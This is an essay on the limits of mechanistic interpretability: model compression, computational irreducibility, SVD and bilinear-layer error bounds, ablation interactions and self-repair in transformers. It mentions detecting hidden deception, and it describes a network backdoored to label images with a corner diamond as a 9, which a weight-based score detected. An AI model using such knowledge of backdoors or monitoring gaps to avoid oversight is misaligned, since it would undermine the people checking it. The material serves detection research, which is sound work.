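In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the size of models with the size of explanations to support their doubt about short explanations. The weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes, while people would ideally like an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They write that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, that might suggest a vastly smaller model would have been enough. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

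However, models are often larger than they need to be. The number of weights sets only an upper limit on the complexity of the function they compute. For instance, if 1,000 neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights, one neuron whose outgoing weights are the sums of theirs can replace them all. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) report that researchers have shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from the usual millions of parameters to about 100,000, and that going much lower is difficult.

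Rudin gives an example from outside neural networks. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, requires more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin, three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. The rules may not make the same predictions as COMPAS, but they suggest that its size is weak evidence of how difficult the task is.

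Still, compressing a model from a terabyte to a kilobyte shrinks it a billionfold, and none of these cases comes close to that. Also, if a model can correctly answer a million unrelated yes/no questions, an exact description of it needs about a million bits, far more than a paragraph contains. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No short rule generates facts like these. Hendrycks and Hiscott are very likely right that a paragraph cannot capture everything a large model does.

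A mechanistic account usually tries to explain one behaviour, which may need a much shorter description than the whole network. A table of the sums of every pair of whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, but the rule for addition is short. If a model has stored a million facts and can also add, an account of how it adds can leave out the facts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that networks which generalise (perform well on new inputs) must contain some structure of this kind. A network that correctly adds pairs of numbers that were not in its training data cannot be relying only on a table of its training examples. This is a good reason to expect some compression, but not necessarily enough for a short account. Recognising pedestrians, like addition, is a single behaviour, but it may have no short rule. Hinton's remark is some evidence that it has none, since programmers spent decades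 looking for one. They had no working network to take apart, though, so their failure is weaker evidence about what researchers can find now.

### The training procedure as a description

Lillicrap and Kording look instead for the compact description in the code that defines a network and how it learns. They observe that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand this code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems, but nobody feels that they grasp how the millions of resulting weights tell a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists, too, ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

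The code determines the weights only in combination with training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, a 2020 review, calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact" and raises the worry that a description of vision might have to include all of ImageNet. Lillicrap and Kording accept that most of the information in the weights comes from the data, and they propose dividing the description into compact principles and non-compact data.

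Some networks need no dataset, such as one that learns the board game Go by playing against itself, because the program generates the training games from the rules. If the training is exactly repeatable, the code, the rules and the seed for the program's random choices determine every weight. So although the finished network may have millions of weights, its Kolmogorov complexity cannot be much more than the length of the code.

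Go also shows that a short description may be of little use. Perfect play can be described very briefly as following every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer could ever finish that calculation, so Lillicrap and Kording are still right that there is no known compact way to judge a Go position, if that means a method a player could use. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of a program, not its running time, so a function can be simple by this measure and still be impossible to compute in practice.

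The training procedure is not a mechanistic account, either. A researcher who wants to know whether a network contains a circuit for deception will learn very little from the training code until she runs it and examines the result. Without the random seed, the procedure may not even determine the mechanism. The 30 recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained on the same task needed different numbers of units.

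Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility that someone will find a compact way to describe trained networks. They suggest that such a description would have to let people write a powerful network directly, without training one. An account could fall well short of this demanding standard and still reliably predict one behaviour.

### Prediction without running the network

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour without doing almost as many steps of computation as the system itself. The difficulty remains even for someone who knows the rule and the starting state perfectly, so it differs from the difficulty of predicting the logistic map. Wolfram also makes clear, in a passage of the book available on the Wolfram Science website, that a pattern may have a compressed description without being reducible.

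Wolfram's 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* applies this idea to trained systems. Most of his evidence comes from grids of cells in which each position follows one of two simple rules. To "train" a grid, he repeatedly switches the rule at a random position and keeps the switch if the result is no worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that would survive for exactly 50 steps. The process found many grids that achieved this, but most appeared to do so through complicated behaviour that happened to last the right time. Wolfram could build a simple solution by hand, placing the second rule at a single well-chosen position, but the random process normally missed it.

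He concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results. He thinks one can trace every step of such a system but should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what it does.

The experiments are suggestive, but the grids are tiny compared with a language model. Wolfram also judged largely from pictures that they contained no identifiable mechanism, and the small transformer that learned modular addition looked opaque too until researchers recognised the Fourier transforms. One of the two rules in the 50-step experiment was rule 146, which Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to simplify. Wolfram calls the processes ones that "we can expect to be" irreducible and doesn't claim to have proved it. His book similarly describes a complicated automaton as one that "appears to be" irreducible.

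Irreducibility matters little for a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, because anyone who wants the output for one input can just run the network. The number of layers is the same for every input. A model with 70 billion parameters does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token, about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and modern chips do this in a fraction of a second. The lack of a shortcut is a problem when the number of steps can grow without limit, as it can for a cellular automaton.

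However, nobody can run a network on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. An account can help by answering a question about many inputs at once. For example, we can ask whether the restaurant network ever recommends a restaurant when the review contains no praise. Without praise, its output is 0.2e − 1.1c, so it recommends the restaurant whenever there are more than 5.5 exclamation marks for each word of complaint. This answer covers every such review without running the network on any of them. Irreducibility does not rule out answers of this sort.

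The objection becomes more serious when a network runs many times. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. If it computed rule 110 by writing out each row in turn, no account of its weights could reveal the millionth row much sooner than running the model would. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish the model, which a mechanistic account describes, from the system that acts, which may include tools, repeated calls and other models.

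Irreducibility can become an argument against relying on interpretability for safety. An AI agent and its surroundings may together be as hard to predict as an ecosystem. If so, even with detailed knowledge of the agent's internals, the most efficient way to find out what it will do is to run it in that exact environment. Coarser models might still make reliable predictions, but only about a few things.

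This is plausible as a claim about the agent's whole course of action, but people often want to know something narrower. Nobody can say what a chess program's fortieth move will be without playing the game, but a programmer who reads the part of the code that generates legal moves can establish that it will never move a bishop like a knight. Wolfram grants that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where shortcuts exist, but he is unsure whether the pockets in trained networks will have anything to do with what people care about. It is an open question whether deception is more like the legality of a chess move, which can be established by reading the code, or like the fortieth move, which can't be known without playing the game.

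The recommended alternative has its own difficulty. Before releasing an agent, developers can test it only in an imitation of the environment where people will use it, because the real environment includes events that have not happened yet. If small differences between the two can change everything the agent does, the results of those tests are in doubt as well.

### Descriptions that people can understand

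A description can be short and quick to run but still mean nothing to a person. Rudin cites a finding from psychology that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Lillicrap and Kording note that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. By contrast, ImageNet networks that researchers have cut down to 100,000 parameters are still not understandable in any meaningful sense.

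Compressing a description of a network further might make it harder to understand. If the shortest program for a function contained a pattern, someone could use the pattern to shorten it, so the shortest program has to look more or less random. A description that suits a human reader will usually be longer, with repetition, familiar names and some explanation of what each part is for.

The limit of about seven items applies to what someone can keep in mind at one moment. Engineers understand airliners without thinking about every component at once, because they can study the parts separately and look up the rest. People could understand a long account of a network in the same way if its parts make sense separately.

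Lillicrap and Kording doubt that complex brain functions will have a compact middle-level description like the gas law. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from as far back as birth. They allow that brains might be strongly modular, which would make them easier to understand. Neurons in a trained network also differ from one another because they have different weights, so they can't be treated like identical molecules, but they could still be studied in groups that do separate jobs.

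Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the further possibility that a network uses "alien concepts", which people cannot understand at all. Such a concept would affect the network's behaviour but have no effective translation into human terms. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien, since people may be able to learn it with effort or a good explanation, as they did with the Fourier method for modular addition.

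Mechanistic interpretability therefore depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans with notes, tools and as much time as they need can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a suitable "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for either form, and they leave defining the complexity class to future work, so nobody can yet test the principle as stated.

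Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. An analogy that follows the physicist David Deutsch suggests that perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But being able to simulate a network does not provide the understanding the field needs. A person with enough paper and time could carry out every multiplication in a network by hand and get the right output, but still have no better idea of why the network gave it.

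If weak optimism is right, researchers could explain most of what a network does, which would be enough for much scientific work, but someone looking for hidden deception needs strong optimism to be right.

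## What explicit linear algebra settles

Explanatory optimism is a bet on what people will one day understand, but anyone who has a network's weights can calculate how leaving out some parts changes its output. How much these calculations can settle depends on which of Cilliers's premises still apply to neural networks.

### Which premises a network satisfies

We can inspect a neural network completely, unlike a brain or a company, because its weights are stored in a file. Together with the code that runs them, the weights are the complete rule for turning inputs into outputs. A forward pass starts with a list of tokens and ends with a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Apart from small rounding differences between chips, the weights, code and input tokens fully determine the logits. Earlier runs affect them only if someone includes those runs in the input.

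A researcher can also change any part, rerun the same input and compare the outputs. She can set neuron 3 of the restaurant network to zero, see a recommendation disappear, and then restore the neuron, whereas a neuroscientist can't return a brain to an earlier state.

Within one forward pass, openness and hidden history no longer count against compression. Nonlinearity still does, and so does Cilliers's observation that behaviour depends on relationships throughout the system, but the researcher now has the network's equation as well as measurements.

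### Openness outside the forward pass

When people act on a model's outputs, they affect the inputs it receives next. Remmelt Ellen, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Remmelt, used this to argue against mechanistic interpretability in messages to a friend in November 2022. He argued that safety depends on how a system's internals interact with their surroundings, and that computation is only a small part of that interaction. Developers also change the internals themselves when they fine-tune a model. Ellen compares the interpretability researcher to a student who learns that the liver filters toxins from the blood, and later finds that it has so many other context-dependent functions that no specialist could capture them all.

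Suppose a website lists only places that the restaurant network recommends. Owners will notice which reviews get them listed and encourage customers to use exclamation marks. A review with no praise, one complaint and six exclamation marks scores −1.1 + 1.2 = 0.1, so the network recommends the restaurant. Leaving neuron 3 out of the account had caused only four misses in 200. That neuron may now decide most cases, even though the weights haven't changed.

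Exact weights help here. The term 0.2e was in the formula all along, so a researcher who had read it could have predicted that exclamation marks would be worth adding. Anything she has proved for every possible input stays true however the environment changes the inputs, as long as the weights stay the same. If developers retrain the model, she can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see exactly what changed, though she will have to check her account again. She can't learn from the weights what happens after an output leaves the network, such as whether a recommended restaurant gives someone food poisoning.

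The friend replied that feedback through the environment was obvious and not by itself a way for things to go wrong. It becomes a problem when people assume that an account they tested on old inputs also covers new ones. Remmelt expects them to do this. He accepts that interpretability may help with narrow AI, but thinks it will give engineers false confidence about more general systems. He offers little evidence for that prediction, but he is right about the scope of the method. Cilliers's premise about open systems again applies in full to an agent that uses tools and later reads the files it wrote.

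### Cilliers on neural networks

*On Paul Cilliers' Approach to Complexity* (Van der Merwe, 2021) quotes two claims about neural networks from Cilliers's 1998 book, *Complexity and Postmodernism*. One is that "the value of any specific weight has no significance", because only patterns of weights across the whole system carry information. The other is that these patterns are so complex that no abstract procedure can describe how the network solves its problem.

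The claim about single weights is nearly right for a transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, wouldn't change the model's behaviour. It would change almost every weight in those matrices, so the old values can't have meant much individually. But the rotation leaves some quantities unchanged, such as the product of a matrix that writes to the stream and a matrix that reads from it, which describes how strongly one layer influences another. Products like this are patterns of weights in Cilliers's sense, and a researcher can calculate them.

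The claim that no abstract procedure is available is false for at least one network. Researchers worked out the Fourier method that a small transformer uses for modular addition. Cilliers himself later conceded that many networks probably reduce to rules.

Van der Merwe argues that Cilliers contradicts himself and has to give up one of two views. Cilliers held that every model of a complex system is provisional and tied to a perspective, so no kind of model is the correct one. He also held that neural networks model complex systems better than rule-based models do, partly because the networks have no central controller and can cope with contradictory information.

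Cilliers might have replied that networks are the best choice by the standards of present-day science, though not the best absolutely. Van der Merwe rejects this because it would leave only our current norms to separate quantum theory from astrology. That seems too quick, because a road map can be provisional and drawn for one purpose, and still serve that purpose better than another map.

Another part of Cilliers's argument is a bigger problem for him. A neural network that models a language is much simpler than the language, so anyone who recommends it already accepts that people can usefully compress a complex system. Cilliers would need a further reason why they can't usefully compress the network too. He could answer that nobody knows what the network misses about the language, but anyone who shortens a description of the network can calculate at least part of what is lost.

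### What a shortened matrix guarantees

A blog post, *Are we Making Interpretability Hard for Ourselves?*, argues that researchers make too little use of having a network's exact function. They mostly probe or perturb the network and infer from its behaviour what each part is for. The post compares this to estimating the slope of an unwieldy function by sampling nearby points. It suggests that networks which generalise well may compute something simpler than people expect, so inspecting the function directly is worth trying. A single matrix is the easiest part to inspect this way.

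A matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Singular value decomposition splits this operation into the patterns that Thibeault and colleagues ranked by strength. Each pattern acts as a channel, with an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value σ. It measures how far x extends along v, multiplies the result by σ, and writes it along u:

Wx = σ1(v1·x)u1 + σ2(v2·x)u2 + …

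The input directions are all at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, and the channels run from strongest to weakest.

A researcher can shorten the description by keeping the k strongest channels and dropping the rest. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix with k channels is closer to W. Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved this in 1936 for the total squared error across all entries, and Leon Mirsky extended it in 1960 to other measures, including the worst-case error. For any input of length 1, the shortened matrix's output differs from W's by at most σ(k+1), the strength of the strongest dropped channel.

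The matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) has singular values 10 and 0.1. The strong channel, with singular value 10, responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the weak one responds to their difference. Dropping the weak channel leaves an approximation whose four entries are all 5. For the input (1, 0), the true output is (5.05, 4.95) and the approximation gives (5, 5), an error of about 0.07. Among inputs of length 1, the error is largest for roughly (0.71, −0.71). The true output is then (0.07, −0.07), which has length 0.1, and the approximation gives zero.

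Looking for small weights would not have revealed that the weaker of the two channels can be dropped with little error, because all four weights matter, as Cilliers would expect. Setting the upper 4.95 to zero, for example, causes an error of 4.95 on the input (0, 1), about 50 times the worst error from dropping that channel.

Storing 100 channels of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 820,000 numbers, or 5% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that σ(k+1) will be small. The singular values of a rotation matrix are all 1, so dropping any channel loses the whole output for some input.

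The limit also applies to the absolute error and grows with the length of the input, so in the example the output for an input of length 50 could be off by 5. On the worst input, the shortened matrix loses the entire output. Whether this matters depends on how the rest of the network uses that output. For this reason, researchers who used such truncations in proofs about a tiny transformer that picks the largest of several numbers had to follow the errors through every later step.

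### Two linear layers

Suppose a network has two layers and no nonlinear steps, so that its output is W2W1x. A researcher simplifies both layers, dropping E1 from the first and E2 from the second. Her account computes

(W2 − E2)(W1 − E1) = W2W1 − W2E1 − E2W1 + E2E1.

W2E1 is the error from simplifying only the first layer, and E2W1 is the error from simplifying only the second. E2E1 appears only when both layers are simplified. The network is linear in its input but not in its weights, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the other.

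Sometimes E2E1 is the whole error. Suppose a single number passes through both layers. Two parts of the first layer multiply it by 5 and −5, and the results add to zero. Two parts of the second layer do the same with 3 and −3. Dropping only the −5 leaves the output at zero, because the second layer still multiplies its input by zero. Dropping only the −3 also leaves the output at zero, because the second layer receives zero. Each part looks unimportant when tested alone, but dropping both raises the output from zero to 15 times the input.

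So omissions can interact even in a system that is linear in its input, and testing them one at a time can miss the interaction. Here the interaction comes from putting one layer after another, whereas Cilliers attributed such surprises to nonlinearity. A second layer can also amplify a small omission. If it multiplies the weak output direction from the earlier example by 1,000, the error of 0.1 becomes 100.

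The researcher can still calculate the error. If each layer's largest singular value is 10 and the strongest channel she drops from each is 0.1, the three error terms are at most 10 × 0.1, 0.1 × 10 and 0.1 × 0.1. For an input of length 1, the total error is at most 2.01, compared with true outputs of length up to 100. To find the exact worst case, she can multiply out both versions and compute the largest singular value of their difference. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, roughly as many as a 70-billion-parameter model performs for one token.

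### Query-key and output-value matrices

Much of a transformer consists of this kind of algebra. Elhage and colleagues rewrote each attention head in terms of two matrices, each the product of two that the model stores separately. The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where the head looks. For tokens i and j with vectors xi and xj, it gives a score, xiᵀW_QKxj. A function called softmax then converts token i's scores into shares A(i,j) that add up to 1. The output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what the head moves, so that the head adds

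A(i,1)·W_OVx1 + A(i,2)·W_OVx2 + …

to token i's vector. Each head works in a narrow space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so both matrices have at most that many nonzero singular values, even if the residual stream has thousands of dimensions. An account can drop all the other channels without any error.

Elhage and colleagues studied simplified models with no MLP layers or normalisation. If someone records the attention weights from one run of such a model and holds them fixed in a second run, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. With a single attention layer, the logits are the sum of a direct path from each token and a path through each head.

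Expanding the weights in this way can explain mistakes. Suppose one attention head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely by attending to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and by promoting both "mind" and "bay" whenever it attends to "keep". It must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in their models' attention heads.

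These models are fully explicit but hardly compressed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the expanded output-value matrix of one head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the algorithm is completely clear but there is far too much to hold in mind.

Elhage and colleagues tried to summarize each attention head's matrix by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A head that copies tokens raises the score of whatever token it looks at, so its matrix should have positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. But this summary has no guarantee like the Eckart–Young theorem. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (4, 5) has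 eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet it lowers the first token's own score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are possible and treat positive eigenvalues as strong but not conclusive evidence of copying.

Holding the shares fixed also leaves out the softmax, which is not linear. Scores of 2 and 0 give shares of 0.88 and 0.12, while scores of 4 and 0 give 0.98 and 0.02, so doubling the scores doesn't double the shares. The activation functions in MLP layers aren't linear either. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, but ReLU(3 − 2) is 1. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. An error that reaches any of these steps may grow, shrink or vanish, and we can't tell which from the singular values of the matrices before it.

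### A linear map for one input

A ReLU network is still piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is equivalent to one matrix and a constant. In the restaurant network, when there are more than twice as many words of praise as quoted phrases, neuron 1 is on and the output is exactly p − 2q − 1.1c + 0.2e. Otherwise the output is −1.1c + 0.2e.

The formula with neuron 1 on includes the −2q term that testing on the reviews didn't reveal, but it doesn't show where it stops being valid. For a review with two words of praise, two quoted phrases and one complaint, the formula gives 2 − 4 − 1.1 = −3.1, while the network gives −1.1. Listing all the patches is infeasible in a large network. With 4,096 neurons, each either on or off, there are up to about 10¹²³³ combinations, though most of them may never occur.

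Many language models use smoother activation functions, so they don't have exact patches. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, still built an exact linear map for a single text. He ran a model on the text and froze three things at the values they took: the attention shares, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. The rest of the computation is linear and yields one matrix per token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The method worked on models from several families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

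The function y = x² shows the limits of this method. Writing it as x·x and freezing one factor at 3 gives 3x, which is exactly right at x = 3 but gives 12 instead of 16 at x = 4. It is wrong even for small changes, giving 9.3 instead of 9.61 at x = 3.1. Golden likewise reports that his matrices would be extremely different a short distance away, and he has to recompute them for every text.

He also found that the matrices have only a few large singular values. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of the strongest directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway". This is weaker evidence of a simple computation than it appears, because a matrix that only has to be right for one input can always be very simple. For any nonzero input and any output, a matrix with at most one nonzero singular value maps that input exactly to that output.

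Testing whether the map affects other texts is more informative. Golden took the matrices from a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed their output into the processing of unrelated sentences. One model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". He gives three examples, one for each of three models, and calls them pilot results.

### Bilinear layers

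Designers can also avoid the problem by choosing nonlinear steps that algebra can handle. A bilinear layer computes two linear functions of its input, Wx and Vx, multiplies them entry by entry, and applies a third matrix to the result. It isn't linear, because doubling the input quadruples the output. But in any chosen output direction, its value is xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric table of how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, split this table into its eigenvectors:

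xᵀQx = λ1(v1·x)² + λ2(v2·x)² + …

The formula is exact, and its terms don't interact. If a researcher drops some of them, the output for an input of length 1 changes by at most the largest absolute value among the dropped λs. This is nearly the same guarantee as for a linear layer, even though this layer is nonlinear and every input may interact with every other.

Any account of the product y = x1·x2 must include x2. Eigendecomposition rewrites the product as ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)², with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. The two terms cancel when only one input is active. For an input of length 1, dropping either term can cause an error of 0.5, as large as the output ever gets, so the decomposition correctly shows that neither term can be left out.

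Pearce and colleagues found a similar pair in a small language model trained on children's stories. One feature activates when a word like "not" coincides with features that favour negative words, and it shifts the prediction towards positive words. Its table of interactions has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only those two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. Across three models, two terms gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, measured only on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained.

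The results for images were cleaner. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping only a handful of the 512 eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues also saw from the weights that one network had learned to rely on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network, they used those pixels to design patterns that made it misclassify digits. An account based only on the network's behaviour on ordinary images could easily have missed this reliance on edge pixels.

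In deeper models, the method needs a set of meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which depend on a dataset, so their exact analysis of the weights starts from an inexact choice of what to analyse. They also warn that an eigenvector may not correspond to a single concept.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to whole transformers. They replaced the softmax with a product of two linear attention patterns, so that each network computes a polynomial, and compared networks by their polynomials' coefficients. Their score runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 exactly when two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor, on every input. Someone who writes an account as a network of the same kind can check it against the original without test data.

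In one experiment, a network that reads house numbers was trained to label any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal the change, but the paper's score detected it and traced it to the digit 9.

A score slightly below 1 is harder to interpret because it measures average agreement on random inputs that look nothing like photographs or text, so it doesn't limit the worst-case error. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the score as a test of whether two networks have the same internal logic. That description is too strong because they designed the score to ignore how a computation is spread over neurons and layers. Two networks that compute the same polynomial by different steps therefore score 1, much as the two sorting programs would.

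These methods do not work on ordinary language models as they stand. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), deployed models still use layers with a nonlinear activation, for which no such table of interactions exists, so anyone who wants bilinear layers has to train a model from scratch. The loss in performance may be small. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers performed as well as the usual kind for the same training time, and only slightly worse for the same amount of data.

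## How omitted parts act together

Researchers don't have an exact table of interactions for ordinary language models, so they usually measure the effect of an omission by experiment. They ablate one component and leave it out of the account if the output barely changes. This method can fail even when every measurement is exact, because the effect of removing one component may depend on which others are still there.

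### Thresholds and caps

Suppose two components send the numbers a and b to a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1). If both numbers are 0.6, the output is 0.2. If either component is missing, the neuron computes ReLU(−0.4), which is 0. A researcher who starts with neither component and adds only one will see the output stay at 0, whichever she adds, and may conclude that neither contributes anything. If she starts with both and removes only one, the output falls by 0.2, whichever she removes. Each then seems responsible for the whole output, and their apparent contributions add up to 0.4, twice the real output.

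A single ReLU neuron has a threshold, and a pair can also produce a cap. If components a and b have the sum s = a + b, then ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) rises with s between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger s. When a = b = 1, the output is 2 − 1 = 1. Removing either component lowers s to 1 and leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Someone who tested the components one at a time would wrongly conclude that an account could omit both.

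The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. For the threshold, the interaction is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so adding the effects of the single removals overstates the components' joint effect. For the cap, it is 1 − 0 = 1, and removing either component alone shows none of their joint effect.

Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the name-completion task, in which the model reads a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. To test a head by removal, they replaced its output with its output on a similar prompt that repeats no name. To test it by addition, they ran the model on that other prompt and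 inserted the head's output from the original prompt.

Adding one of the heads that copy the right name widened the gap by 2.6, but removing the same head narrowed it by only 0.3, as we would expect with a cap. Heads that help detect the repeated name behaved like inputs to a threshold, since adding one alone did almost nothing but removing it did harm. In GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between the effects of adding and removing a head was 0.15, so a researcher's list of important heads would depend mostly on which test they used.

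### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when a model loses a component and the rest of the network makes up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how strongly each layer's output pushed towards the model's top answer. Then they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. The total push towards the top answer usually fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although they had expected it to fall by at least that much.

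"The Hydra Effect" reports that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, a later one contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate in this way from dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts off, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

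In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. For Pythia-1B, a small open model, the text was a million tokens of its training data. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and erratic. A network could compensate fully for a removed head on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head.

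Some of this repair happens without any other component responding. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, normalisation divides it by a smaller number, so everything left in it has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Without the head, the other components contribute 9.5, but if the divisor also falls by 2%, the logit is about 9.7, a loss of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this a rough figure.

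Repair can also come from a component that was offsetting the ablated one. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the response to it, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no backup has become active.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is generally what self-repair is. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. They then gradually reduced the signal in those neurons. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 changed steadily, roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those opposed the signal. A dormant backup would instead do nothing until the signal fell below some level. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response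 at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the full range. They chose the 81 directions because these promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

The effects of single removals can mislead even when they are measured correctly. In the example with 1 and −0.7, removing the early component loses 0.3, removing the later one gains 0.7, and removing both loses 0.3. The interaction is 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.7. The example has no threshold or cap; the interaction arises because the later component reads what the early one writes, as with the two linear layers in the previous section.

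Self-repair may weaken as models grow. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models on the name-completion task, ablating enough heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The model with 410 million parameters made up for the whole loss, while the model with 12 billion still lost about 0.38 logits. In normal operation, some heads in the smaller model lower the right name's logit by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model can compensate much more by reducing this suppression. The comparison covers only one task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, but if the trend holds more widely, it would help researchers who rely on single ablations.

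Self-repair matters most when someone acts on an account. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small changes a logit gap of 2.57 by only 0.28. An account that lists those three heads could be accurate about the intact model, but a developer who deleted them to remove the ability would fail, because eight other heads also copy names. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

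### How an error grows with depth

The effect of an omission in an early layer also passes through every later layer. Suppose the omission shifts the residual stream by 0.001, and each of the next ten layers can at most double a disturbance. The shift is at most 0.002 after one layer, 0.004 after two, and 0.001 × 2¹⁰ = 1.024 after ten, which could easily change the model's answer. With 80 layers the bound would be about 10²¹, which is too loose to be useful.

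The real growth is usually far smaller, partly because the calculation assumes that the disturbance points in the worst possible direction at every layer. Suppose one layer doubles disturbances in direction x and halves those in direction y, while the next does the reverse. Each layer can double a disturbance, so the calculation allows a fourfold increase, but the two layers together leave every disturbance unchanged.

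Trained models also seem to damp small disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, a 2024 paper, describes gradually changing the activations after a model's first layer from those for one prompt to those for another. The output stays nearly the same within one region, changes abruptly at a boundary, and then settles again in the next region. The path usually crosses only one boundary, though hundreds or thousands of neurons' gates may change sign along it. So most of these sign changes, which are what make the network nonlinear, hardly affect the output. Untrained models have no such regions, and the boundaries get sharper with more training and in larger models.

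Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found the same kind of plateau in six newer models. When they rotated the activations at an early layer by increasing angles, small rotations had little effect on the activations at the second-to-last layer.

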